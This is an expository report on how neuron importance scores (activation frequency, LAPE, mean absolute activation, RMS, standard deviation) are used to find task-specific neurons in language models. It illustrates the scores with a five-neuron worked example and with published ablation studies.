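# Neuron importance scores beyond activation frequency

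## Neurons, tasks and importance scores

A neuron importance score assigns each neuron in a neural network a number for how much it matters on a given set of inputs. Researchers who study large language models use these scores to find the neurons behind a particular ability, such as writing code or making a verb agree with its subject. They score every neuron, select the highest-scoring ones, and then examine, amplify or switch off those neurons. The simplest score counts how often a neuron is active on inputs that call for the ability. Other scores measure how strongly the neuron is active, how much its activity varies, or how much switching it off changes the model's output.

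Researchers need some way to filter neurons, because the models have far too many to inspect one by one. Li and Subramani (2026) worked mainly with small models of two to four billion parameters in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, and even these had between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons each. Different scores rank different neurons highest, so the choice of score largely determines which neurons researchers inspect.

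### Inside a feed-forward layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token position through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their outputs to the running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. In its plain form the feed-forward block computes

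f(x) = W_out · σ(W_in · x)

Here x is the vector at one position. The matrix W_in maps it to a much longer vector, the activation function σ acts on each entry separately, and the matrix W_out maps the result back to the original length. Many models also add constant terms, which don't affect the argument.

A neuron is one entry of the longer vector. It has one set of input weights in W_in and one set of output weights in W_out. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and altering model components, calls these the neuron's key weight and value weight. The neuron's activation is the number σ(k · x), where k is the key weight. The layer's output is the sum of all the value weights, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, so a neuron with zero activation contributes nothing. A neuron always moves the residual stream along the same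 line, and only the amount (and in some models the sign) depends on the input.

A neuron has a separate activation at every token position, so a fifty-token prompt gives fifty values per neuron, and anyone computing a score must choose which to use. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses only the value at the last position, where the model predicts the next token.

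One could also look at the entries of the layer's output, after W_out. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two places in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. They found that circuits, meaning small sets of components that account for a behaviour, were about a hundred times smaller when built from activations before W_out than when built from the layer's outputs. They tentatively explain this by the fact that σ acts on each entry separately, which creates pressure during training for meaningful quantities to line up with single entries, whereas no such pressure exists after W_out.

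### ReLU, GELU and gated units

The original transformer used the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Many later models replaced it with one of two smoother functions: GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, or Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), also called SiLU. Both stay close to ReLU for large inputs but dip below zero for moderately negative ones. For an input of −1, ReLU gives 0, GELU about −0.16 and Swish about −0.27.

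Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, went further and gave each neuron two sets of input weights instead of one. In the SwiGLU version the layer computes

f(x) = W_out · (Swish(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_up · x))

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. In Shazeer's tests every gated variant filled in missing text slightly better than ReLU did (a log-perplexity of 1.636 for SwiGLU against 1.677, lower being better), a success for which he offered no explanation except "divine benevolence". The field took it up anyway. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with SwiGLU layers.

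With two inputs, "the activation" can be ambiguous. *Prox* (2026), a paper on making these layers more efficient to run, distinguishes the W_up branch, the gate after Swish, and their product. W_out multiplies the product, so the product is the activation as defined above.

That product can be large and negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that this happens when the gate input is strongly positive and the input on the other branch is strongly negative. With inputs of 2 and −3, for instance, the activation is about −5.3, and the neuron subtracts its value weight from the residual stream instead of adding it. They also warn against treating Swish as a slightly rounded ReLU, since they found neurons for which the small negative values of the gate clearly mattered.

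Models with gated SiLU or GELU layers do not produce exact zeros, as *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) notes. By contrast, *BitSparse* (2026) reports that about 93% of feed-forward activations are exactly zero in Nemotron-H-8B, a recent model whose layers use the square of ReLU. An "active" neuron in a ReLU model is therefore simply one with a nonzero activation, while researchers have to choose a definition for a SwiGLU model.

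### Attention neurons

Attention blocks have no hidden layer of this kind, but researchers have defined neurons in them too. Each block contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the vectors at all positions by a value matrix, takes a weighted average over positions, and multiplies the average by an output matrix. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, call the entries of the value matrix's output "value" neurons and the entries of the weighted average "pre-out" neurons. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) pairs a row of the value matrix with a column of the output matrix, which gives each attention neuron a key weight and a value weight, like a feed-forward neuron.

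Nothing in this path makes activations more likely to be positive than negative. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) plots the activations of pre-out neurons. Most have a roughly symmetric distribution with a peak around zero, while a minority are centred elsewhere or have two peaks. Counting activations above zero is therefore of little use for pre-out neurons, and Pochinkov and Schoots dropped this measure for them. In this report, "neuron" without the qualifier "attention" means a feed-forward neuron.

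### Score, select, intervene

Most searches for task neurons follow the same procedure. A researcher collects activations on a task set (inputs that exemplify the ability) and usually on a reference set of more general inputs. The researcher then turns each neuron's activations into a score, selects the neurons with the highest scores, and intervenes on them to observe the effect.

Pochinkov and Schoots wanted to remove a model's ability to write code while preserving its other abilities. They used program code from GitHub as the task set and the Pile, a broad text collection from which they had filtered most of the code, as the reference set. For each neuron, they divided its importance on the task set by its importance on the reference set. A score like this, which compares a neuron's importance on the task with its importance elsewhere, is a contrast score. They deleted the 2% of feed-forward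 neurons with the highest ratios and recomputed the scores on the damaged model. They repeated this for fifty rounds, checking next-token accuracy on both sets after each round. As a baseline, they also deleted neurons at random. In OPT-6.7B, the largest OPT model they tried, accuracy on code had dropped by around 80% when accuracy on general text had dropped by 20%.

Others arrange the steps differently. Li and Subramani scored neurons separately on each of 1,000 examples of a task, took the top 10% for each example, and then kept the neurons that appeared in at least half of those lists. This can select different neurons than averaging first and ranking afterwards, because a neuron that fires rarely but very strongly can have a high average score but appear in fewer than half of the lists. Shilov and colleagues started without a task. They scored neurons on ten million prompts, kept the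 top five per layer for each prompt, grouped neurons that often appeared together, and then asked what each group was for.

The intervention is usually an ablation, in which the researcher replaces a neuron's activation and lets the rest of the model run. The replacement can be zero, the neuron's average activation, or its activation on another input, and this choice can affect the result. The researcher then measures the effect with an output metric, a number that represents performance on the task. A common metric is the logit difference. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, for example "Paris" minus "Rome". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this metric partly because it can reveal components that push the model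 away from the right answer. Accuracy is cruder because it changes only when the model's top answer changes.

A set of neurons is necessary for a behaviour if removing them destroys it, and sufficient if keeping only them preserves it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives almost the same definitions. A handful of neurons cannot run a language model without attention and the other layers, so Shilov and colleagues test sufficiency within stated layers by ablating the other neurons in those layers and leaving the remaining layers intact.

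One of their groups consists of six neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which raise the probability of words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". On 8,000 prompts that end in "an", setting the six to zero shifted the model's next-token probabilities by a median of 4.99 in KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another (zero if they are identical). Keeping the six, along with four neurons that matter on many kinds of text, and zeroing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers produced a shift of only 0.053. When only the four general-purpose neurons were kept, the median shift was 3.15, so those layers do matter on such prompts.

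Sufficiency and necessity do not imply each other. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that other pathways may be equally sufficient, so a set of neurons could produce the behaviour even if the model could do without them. In a second test of sufficiency, the researcher copies activations from a run on the original prompt into a run on an altered prompt and checks whether the right answer returns. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) treats copying in that direction as evidence of sufficiency and copying in the opposite direction as evidence of necessity, and stresses that the two are not symmetric.

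### Three senses of "important"

Researchers use the word "important" for answers to three separate questions:

- Does the neuron respond to the task's inputs?
- Does the output depend on the neuron?
- Does the neuron matter to this task more than to others?

To find out whether a neuron responds to a task, one runs the task set and looks at the activations, which takes little compute even for a large model. But Zhang and colleagues caution that a high activation "does not guarantee causal necessity", since a later layer may cancel what the neuron has added. They recommend using such measurements to narrow down the candidates before more rigorous tests. If the task set fails to elicit the behaviour, the relevant neurons won't activate and the score will miss them.

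Showing that a model depends on a neuron for a task requires an intervention, or at least an estimate of what an intervention would do. Pochinkov and Schoots score neurons by their activations alone, assuming that a neuron's default is zero and that departures from zero carry information. This is plausible, but it infers dependence from a measurement of response. Their evidence for it comes from the pruning they do after scoring.

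Even a proven effect leaves open the third question, whether the component is specific to the task. Li and Subramani point out that a component may be critical for one task only because it is critical for every task. When they ablated sets of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's set often did about as much harm as removing the task's own. Sets of single neurons were much more task-specific. A contrast score is meant to include the comparison between tasks in the score itself. But if it is computed from importances that measure only response, a high ratio means that the neuron responds more to the task than to other text, not that the output depends on the neuron.

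### A worked example

Five imaginary neurons are enough to pull these senses apart. Suppose that a model's output metric on a prompt is

m = 0.1A + 0.5B + C + min(D + E, 2)

where each letter stands for one neuron's activation on that prompt. There are ten task prompts and ten reference prompts, with the following activations. All activations not listed are zero.

| Neuron | On ten task prompts | On ten reference prompts | Part in the metric | In plain words |
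|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 on all ten | 3.0 on all ten | 0.1A | always on |
| B | 0.2 on nine | 0.2 on one | 0.5B | frequent and weak |
| C | 5.0 on two | 0.1 on two | C | rare and decisive |
| D | 2.0 on six | 2.0 on three | min(D + E, 2), with E | duplicate of E |
| E | 2.0 on the same six as D | 2.0 on the same three as D | min(D + E, 2), with D | duplicate of D |

Neuron A is a steady background signal that has the same value for any text. Real models have rough counterparts. Shilov and colleagues set aside 17 "always on" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, defined as those that ranked among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts. Neuron B is active on nearly every task prompt and rarely on other prompts, but it barely changes the output. Neuron C is silent on most prompts, as a detector for an unusual construction might be, but when it fires at full strength it outweighs everything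 else in the formula. It is active just as often on the reference prompts, but at a fiftieth of the strength.

D and E do the same job. Their shared term has a maximum of 2, and either neuron reaches it alone. The group of six "an" neurons behaves similarly. Shilov and colleagues found that removing any one did almost no damage, while removing several together began to disrupt the prediction.

On a task prompt where A, B, D and E are active and C is not, the metric is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 + 2 = 2.4. It averages 2.59 over the ten task prompts and 0.93 over the ten reference prompts. These averages don't depend on which prompts B and C share with the duplicates.

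The example is simpler than a transformer in three ways. Each neuron has one activation per prompt, whereas a neuron in a transformer has one at every token. None of the activations is negative, so the five neurons behave like ReLU neurons rather than SwiGLU neurons. All five act directly on the output, whereas a neuron in an early layer of a real model also changes the activations of neurons in later layers.

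## Activation frequency as a score

The frequency score of a neuron is the share of inputs on which its activation is above zero. Pochinkov and Schoots write it as

I_freq(D, n) = #{d ∈ D : z(d) > 0} / #D

where D is a set of inputs, n is a neuron, z(d) is its activation on input d, and # means "number of". A neuron that fires on 30 of 100 inputs scores 0.3. Their contrast score then becomes

I_freq(task, n) / (I_freq(reference, n) + ε)

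The small constant ε prevents division by zero when a neuron never fires on the reference set. A neuron that fires equally often on both sets gets a ratio of about 1.

Activation frequency depends on whether an "input" is a token or a whole text. A neuron that fires on exactly one token of every fifty-token sentence has a frequency of 2% if the inputs are tokens and 100% if they are sentences.

The score is popular partly because it is easy to compute. A researcher runs the texts through the model once and keeps one counter per neuron, without computing gradients, supplying right answers or choosing an output metric. In a ReLU network the score also has a clear meaning, since it is the share of inputs on which the neuron contributes anything to its layer's output.

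Activation frequency also has the advantage of not depending on scale. For any positive c, ReLU(c·x) = c·ReLU(x), so one could double a neuron's input weights and halve its output weights without changing what the model does. This would double the neuron's average activation but leave its frequency unchanged. One can therefore compare the frequencies of two neurons with very different typical activations without correcting for scale.

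### Counting zeros in image networks

The count came to language models from work on shrinking image classifiers. *Network Trimming* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2016) defined a neuron's average percentage of zeros (APoZ) as the share of its outputs that are exactly zero after the ReLU. In a ReLU network, this is one minus the frequency score. The paper also treats each channel of a convolutional layer as a neuron. A channel applies one filter at every position of an image, so its zeros are counted over positions as well as images. The survey *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) contrasts this count with criteria that use the variance or entropy of a channel's output.

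Hu and colleagues ran VGG-16, a standard image classifier of the time, on 50,000 validation images. They found 631 neurons that output zero more than 90% of the time. Each layer's average percentage of zeros (APoZ) ranged from 31% in an early layer to 93% in the last convolutional layer. They argued that a neuron whose output is nearly always zero can contribute very little to later layers. They removed the neurons whose APoZ was more than one standard deviation above their layer's average, retrained the network from the remaining weights, and repeated the procedure.

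After six rounds of trimming on two large layers, the network had 2.59 times fewer parameters. Its top five guesses included the right class for 89.8% of images, compared with 88.4% for the original network. Retraining accounts for some of this accuracy. Trimming many layers at once lowered accuracy to 46.7%, and retraining raised it to 89.6%. The original network appears not to have had the same extra training, and the experiments include no randomly trimmed network for comparison. The results show that a network can do without its least often active neurons if it is retrained, but not that those neurons were doing nothing.

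Researchers who look for task neurons also select the neurons that fire most frequently, which assumes that these neurons matter most. Hu and colleagues assumed only that neurons that rarely fire matter little, so their results are not evidence for or against the importance of the most active neurons.

### On and off states in translation models

Tan, Wu and Monz (2024), in *Neuron Specialization*, applied the count to translation models with ReLU layers and treated each translation direction, such as English to Arabic, as a task. They recorded which neurons were active for at least one token in each validation sentence and added up these records for each direction. Within each layer, they took the most frequently active neurons until these accounted for 95% of the total count. The resulting "specialised" sets were large, containing about three quarters of the neurons.

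In a model trained on 30 languages paired with English, the sets for translating into languages of the same family shared more neurons than the sets for translating into unrelated languages. This held even for Arabic and Hebrew, which use different scripts. Maltese overlapped with the Romance languages, from which it has borrowed many words. The sets became more alike from layer to layer in the encoder, which reads the source sentence, and less alike in the decoder, which writes the translation.

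Tan and colleagues then continued training, but for each direction they updated the input weights of only that direction's neurons. Translation quality rose by an average of 1.3 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. When they gave each direction a random 70% of the neurons instead, quality fell by 0.2 points. A rival method, which finds the relevant weights by fine-tuning the model separately for each direction, raised quality by 0.5 points, but finding the weights took 33 hours, compared with five minutes for counting.

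The random control is good evidence that on/off states carry information about the task, but it is not evidence that the original model depended on the selected neurons, because the gain came from further training. The method also selects neurons for each direction without comparing directions, so a neuron that fires on every sentence is selected for all of them. Tan and colleagues restricted the method to ReLU and left GELU for later work.

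### Language activation probability entropy

The best-known frequency score for language models compares a neuron's firing rates across several languages. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) call it language activation probability entropy (LAPE) in *Language-Specific Neurons*. They computed it in four steps from 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language.

1. For each neuron and each language k, estimate the probability p_k that the neuron is active on a token of that language.
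2. Divide these probabilities by their sum, which gives shares p′_k that add up to 1.
3. Compute the entropy of the shares, LAPE = −Σ p′_k log p′_k. It is low when one or two languages account for most of the firing and highest when all languages have equal shares.
4. Keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, and assign a neuron to a language only if its probability there exceeds a threshold.

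If a neuron is active on 60% of French tokens and 5% of tokens in each of six other languages, the French share is 0.67, each other share is 0.056, and the entropy is 1.23 (with natural logarithms). A neuron active on 60% of tokens in all seven languages has the maximum entropy, 1.95.

The threshold is needed because step 2 discards the overall rate. A neuron that is active on 0.6% of French tokens and 0.05% of tokens in each other language would also get 1.23. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses LAPE to choose neurons for further training, gives this reason for discarding neurons that are inactive everywhere. Tang and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of all the probabilities, which was 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2.

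In LLaMA-2, which has gated layers, Tang and colleagues call a neuron active when the output of its gate is above zero. *On the Limitations of Language Targeted Pruning* (2024) notes that this is a simplification. The criterion ignores the other factor of the activation, so LAPE in such a model is based only on how often the gate's output is positive.

To test the selection, Tang and colleagues set the chosen neurons to zero. In LLaMA-2 7B, this mainly hurt the model's text prediction in the language whose neurons were zeroed. They also had the 70B version answer open-ended questions, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese score from 4.30 to 2.46, while zeroing a random set lowered it only to 4.18. Zeroing the French neurons lowered the French score from 4.19 to 2.50. Related languages were not fully separated. The Spanish score fell from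 3.51 to 2.01 without the Spanish neurons, but also to 2.29 without the French ones. Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons. The definition allows such sharing because, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out, a neuron can count as specific to several languages as long as its entropy is low.

Tang and colleagues also tried other ways to select neurons in LLaMA-2 7B. Switching off the neurons that were active on more than 95% of a language's tokens produced no clear language-specific pattern. When they kept the entropy calculation but replaced firing probabilities with mean activation values, switching off one language's neurons also damaged others, for example Spanish when the neurons were selected for Indonesian. Activation frequency did badly on its own in this experiment but was useful when compared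 across languages.

Others have since used LAPE widely. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies it to programming languages. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applies it to neurons and to the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of rarely active units. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) covered 21 languages in *Language Arithmetics*. In Llama-3.1-8B, they switched off the neurons of the language a question was asked in and added the average activation of a target language's neurons. The model then answered in the target language 55.4% of the time. They found most language neurons in the later layers, whereas Tang and colleagues had found them in both the early and late layers.

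### LAPE against other selections

Two papers from 2026 compare LAPE with selections that don't rely on counting. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) trace the model's output backwards, dividing it among the neurons according to their contribution. They then look for neurons whose contributions are concentrated in a few examples of one language. They set equal numbers of neurons to zero in LLaMA2-7B and measure accuracy on a test in the language each set was selected for.

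| Test | No neurons removed | LAPE | Random | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.8% | 45.8% | 42.5% | 34.8% |
| Chinese | 34.7% | 34.1% | 31.7% | 33.1% |
| Vietnamese | 37.2% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 22.3% |

Removing LAPE's neurons did less harm than removing random ones in all three languages, and so did removing CRANE's Chinese neurons. Random sets probably include general-purpose neurons, which LAPE is designed to exclude, so more harm doesn't mean a set is more specific. CRANE's own sets were far from specific, since removing its Vietnamese neurons also lowered English performance from 45.8% to 35.2%.

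Le and Li's results on open-ended questions are harder to reconcile with the earlier findings. Without LAPE's Chinese neurons, the graded quality of Chinese answers rose slightly, from 2.37 to 2.67. Tang and colleagues had reported a steep fall on similar questions, though in a model ten times as large. The small model's answers were already poor, which left little room for a decline. CRANE covers only one small model and three languages, so it gives reason to doubt that LAPE's neurons are always necessary but supports little beyond that.

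*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) goes further into why counting might miss neurons. Its method compares the full distribution of a neuron's gate output in each language. For two languages with densities p and q, the overlap is

∫ min(p(v), q(v)) dv

which is 1 if the distributions coincide and 0 if they share no values. The method selects neurons for which one language, or a small group of languages, overlaps little with the rest. A neuron can qualify even if its gate is always positive, or always negative, provided that the values differ between languages.

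The test replaced each selected neuron's gate output with its average over the other languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the new single-language neurons did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to their own language as replacing LAPE's, measured on Wikipedia text. Replacing the 989 neurons that both methods selected raised the loss on their own language by 0.265 on average, compared with 0.103 for the 3,598 that only LAPE selected. Counting activations had found some neurons with a real effect, but had mixed them with a larger number of weaker ones.

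Tang and colleagues found only 836 English neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, against about 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language, and guessed that a dominant language needs fewer. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE assigned 61 neurons to English, and replacing them had almost no effect. The distribution method found 188, and replacing these raised the loss on English by 1.47, which means that the probability of the right next token fell to roughly a quarter of its previous value. Across three models, between 63% and 72% of the English neurons found by the distribution method had a negative average gate output on English text. A score based on how often values are positive will tend to miss such neurons, so the small number of English neurons in the earlier study may be partly due to the counting method.

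The size of the advantage depends on the intervention, however. Setting the same 188 English neurons to zero raised the loss by only 0.011, because these neurons are already close to zero on English text. Summed over all seven languages, zeroing did about as much damage with the new selection (2.61) as with LAPE's (2.84), although the new selection contained a third fewer neurons. LAPE did better on Chinese and Japanese, partly because the new method puts many neurons for these languages into a shared Chinese-Japanese group.

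Refining the frequency-based score also narrows its gap with the distribution method. One later variant of LAPE subtracts a multiple of the neuron's highest firing probability from its entropy, which favours neurons that fire often in at least one language. With equal numbers of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, the distribution method's ratio of damage in the target language to damage elsewhere was four to eight times higher than plain LAPE's, but only 1.1 to 1.9 times higher than the variant's. In the smaller SmolLM3-3B, the distribution method's ratio was 2.6 to 3.5 times higher than the variant's.

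### Where the count goes wrong

The five neurons of the worked example show what gets lost. With ε = 0.01 their scores are as follows.

| Neuron | Frequency on task | Frequency on reference | Contrast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (frequent and weak) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 8.2 |
| D and E (duplicates) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.9 each |
| A (always on) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| C (rare and decisive) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.95 |

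C ranks last, although it adds an average of 1.0 to the output metric on the task prompts, out of a total of 2.59, while B ranks first and adds 0.09. C fires on two prompts in each set, and the count treats activations of 5.0 and 0.1 the same. Entropy would not help here, because if we treat the task and reference sets as two languages, B has the lowest entropy and C ties with A for the highest.

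Without the contrast, A would rank first with a score of 1.0. Any neuron that is on for all text will rank at the top by raw frequency for every task. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) includes a baseline of this type, which selects the neurons that stay above zero throughout every sentence of a language. The selected sets are large and overlap between languages. Dividing by the reference frequency mostly fixes this, since an always-on neuron gets a ratio near 1. But it cannot separate A from C, whose ratios would both be exactly 1 if ε were zero.

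B ranks first for a different reason. The count doesn't depend on a neuron's output weights or on what later layers do with its contribution, so even a perfect record of when a neuron fires describes only how it responds to inputs, not how it affects the model's output.

These problems would exist even in an ideal ReLU network. In networks with other activation functions, zero is also a doubtful threshold for calling a neuron active. GELU and Swish outputs have the same sign as their inputs, so one can still count positive values, but a neuron with a negative input can have a nonzero output. The count also treats inputs of 0.01 and 5 alike while separating 0.01 from −0.01, even though those two give almost the same output.

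Activation frequency is a worse score in gated layers. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* measured how often values were above zero in Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B. The gate output was positive about 25% of the time on average in Llama and 29% in SmolLM3, with large differences between layers. The product of the two branches, which is the neuron's actual activation, was positive 50% of the time in every layer, to within 0.2 percentage points. The product is positive whenever its factors have the same sign, so if the second factor is as likely to be positive as negative, the product is positive half the time regardless of the gate. When computed from the product instead of the gate, LAPE kept between 14% and 26% of its selectivity, the ratio of damage in the target language to damage elsewhere. The distribution method kept between 50% and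 71%.

In modern gated models, researchers have to measure activation frequency at the gate, even though the gate output is not what the output projection receives. This method doesn't work for attention neurons, whose activations are mostly spread evenly around zero.

### Thresholds other than zero

One fix is to count only large activations. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Dou et al., 2025) does this for models that take both images and text. It counts the inputs on which the absolute value |z(d)| exceeds a threshold τ, so large negative activations count too. This removes the problem of signs in gated layers and makes the count usable for attention neurons. The paper's pruning method adds this frequency to three other scores, based on magnitude and spread, so its results don't show how much the threshold helps.

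In the worked example, the repair succeeds. With a threshold of 1, B never counts as active, so its ratio drops to 0. C counts as active on two task prompts and no reference prompts, so its ratio becomes 0.2 / 0.01 = 20, the highest of the five. The scores of A, D and E don't change.

C's score of 20 depends on ε, though, because its reference frequency is now zero. With ε = 0.001 the score would be 200, and with ε = 0.1 it would be 2. The exact threshold can also change the ranking. At τ = 0.15, B's activations of 0.2 still count, and with ε = 0.1 B ranks first again, with 4.5 against 2 for C. A researcher who doesn't already know which neuron is decisive has no obvious way to choose between these settings.

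With a fixed threshold, the score is also no longer independent of scale. Doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights leaves the model's behavior unchanged, but the neuron crosses the threshold more often. One could avoid this by giving each neuron its own threshold, such as the value it exceeds on 5% of all tokens, and comparing how often it exceeds that value on the task and reference sets. This count would pick up C's rare strong activations and still take little compute. But it would still measure response, and B would score well because its few activations on the reference prompts are no stronger than its many activations on the task.

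## Activation magnitude and spread as scores

Averaging the size of a neuron's activations is the obvious way to account for their strength, which a frequency count ignores. Pochinkov and Schoots define three scores that measure activation size or variation, and compare them with the frequency score in experiments on removing coding ability.

### Strength, spread and output weights

For a set of inputs D and a neuron n with activation z(d) on input d, the mean absolute activation, the root mean square (RMS) and the standard deviation are

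I_abs(D, n) = (1/#D) · Σ |z(d)|

I_rms(D, n) = √( (1/#D) · Σ z(d)² )

I_std(D, n) = √( (1/#D) · Σ (z(d) − z̄)² )

where z̄ is the neuron's average activation over D. A contrast score divides the value on the task set by the value on the reference set plus ε, as with frequency.

The mean absolute activation and the RMS both measure how far a neuron's activation typically is from zero. Pochinkov and Schoots measure from zero because the activations of most neurons cluster there. They justify the standard deviation using information theory. A neuron whose activation is always the same carries no information about the input, however large that activation is, whereas a neuron that takes many different values can carry a lot.

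All three scores include negative activations as well as positive ones, so they can be used for gated layers and attention neurons, where counting values above zero doesn't work. They differ in how much weight they give to rare, large activations. If a neuron has an activation of 1,000 on one token in 10,000 and zero on the rest, its mean absolute activation is 0.1 but its RMS is 10.

Each score also corresponds to a kind of ablation. Setting a neuron to zero changes its activation by |z|, so I_abs is the average size of that change and I_rms is its root mean square. Replacing the activation with its average, z̄, changes it by |z − z̄|, and I_std is the root mean square of that change. It follows that I_rms² = z̄² + I_std². A neuron with a large constant activation has a high I_rms and an I_std of zero, so setting it to zero changes the layer's output on every input, while replacing it with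 its average changes nothing.

These statistics describe the neuron's activation but not its output weights. Another score, activation times output norm, multiplies the activation's magnitude |z| by ‖v‖, the length of the neuron's value weight. The neuron adds z·v to the residual stream, so |z|·‖v‖ is how far it moves the stream at that position. In a ReLU layer, this product is also independent of scale, like the frequency score but unlike the three statistics.

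### The five neurons again

The worked example gives the following scores, again with ε = 0.01.

| Neuron | Mean absolute activation on task | Mean absolute activation on reference | Ratio of means | Ratio of RMS values | Standard deviation on task | Ratio of standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (rare and decisive) | 1.0 | 0.02 | 33 | 41 | 2.0 | 40 |
| B (frequent and weak) | 0.18 | 0.02 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
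| D and E (duplicates) | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 each | 1.4 each | 0.98 | 1.1 each |
| A (always on) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking by mean absolute activation on the task alone puts A first, as raw frequency did, so measuring strength alone doesn't lower the rank of neurons that are always on. Comparing against the reference set brings A's score down to 1.0. The frequency ratio also makes this comparison, but it put C last. C ranks first only when the score also accounts for strength, because its activations on the reference prompts are a fiftieth as strong as those on the task prompts.

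Scoring by standard deviation removes A without a reference set, because A never varies, but discarding a neuron for that reason is risky. A sixth neuron with an activation of 3.0 on every task prompt and zero on every reference prompt would separate the two sets perfectly, yet its standard deviation would be zero on both. B has a milder form of the same problem. It is on for nine task prompts and one reference prompt, which gives the same spread in both sets, so its ratio would be 1 without ε.

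B still ranks second by the ratio of means, although it adds only 0.09 to the output metric. A ratio cancels absolute size, so a neuron with small activations can score as highly as one with large activations. Subtracting the reference mean from the task mean avoids this, giving differences of 0.98 for C, 0.6 each for D and E, 0.16 for B and 0 for A. However, these differences depend on scale, as raw magnitudes do.

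Multiplying A's score by the norm of its output weights helps only if a small norm is the reason its coefficient in the metric is just 0.1. In that case, A's raw score falls from 3.0 to 0.3, behind D and E at 1.2 and C at 1.0. If the norm is large but the weights point in a direction that hardly affects this metric, A stays first. The norm makes almost no difference to a ratio, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, so it can change a ranking only when the researcher ranks raw scores or differences.

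### Removing code from language models

Pochinkov and Schoots tested these scores on OPT, Galactica and Pythia, three families of text-generating models with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words. OPT has ReLU layers and the others have GELU layers. They calculated the scores from 100,000 token predictions for each round of pruning, since using a million made the pruning more selective but slower.

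They followed the procedure described earlier, deleting 2% of the neurons in each of fifty rounds. To delete a feed-forward neuron, they set its input and output weights to zero. They summarised each run by the largest gap between the drops in accuracy on code and on the Pile at any point in the run. The gaps with mean absolute activation as the score were as follows.

| Neurons removed | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
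|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

In the largest OPT model, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35% when accuracy on the Pile had fallen by 5%. By the time perplexity on the Pile had doubled, perplexity on code had risen 64-fold. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better.) The result also depends on the pair of tasks. Python was harder to separate from code in general than code was from the Pile, while in image classifiers the ability to recognise birds separated cleanly from the rest.

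Feed-forward neurons were much more selective than attention neurons in OPT, but the two were about equally selective in Pythia. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, explains the difference. They had expected the opposite effect, since dropout should encourage a network to spread each ability over redundant neurons. Their explanation is a guess, because Pythia was the only one of the four models trained without dropout. Removing whole attention heads worked worst in the three text-generating models.

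The choice among the four scores hardly mattered for feed-forward neurons in OPT but mattered a good deal in Galactica. OPT's ReLU layers, in which a positive activation has the clearest meaning, may be relevant, but Galactica also differs from OPT in its training data and in having no bias terms, so the cause is unclear.

The ranking of the scores changed when Pochinkov and Schoots reversed the task, removing general text ability while keeping code. Mean absolute activation no longer came first for feed-forward neurons, and some of the scores did worse than random deletion when applied to attention. They also measured accuracy differently in this test, which could explain part of the change. They counted a prediction as right if the correct token was among the model's top ten, and they left out the fifty most common tokens. Over all the tests, they found mean absolute activation the most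 reliable of the four scores, though not the best in each case. They inferred from the large differences in Galactica that some scores they had not tried may work better.

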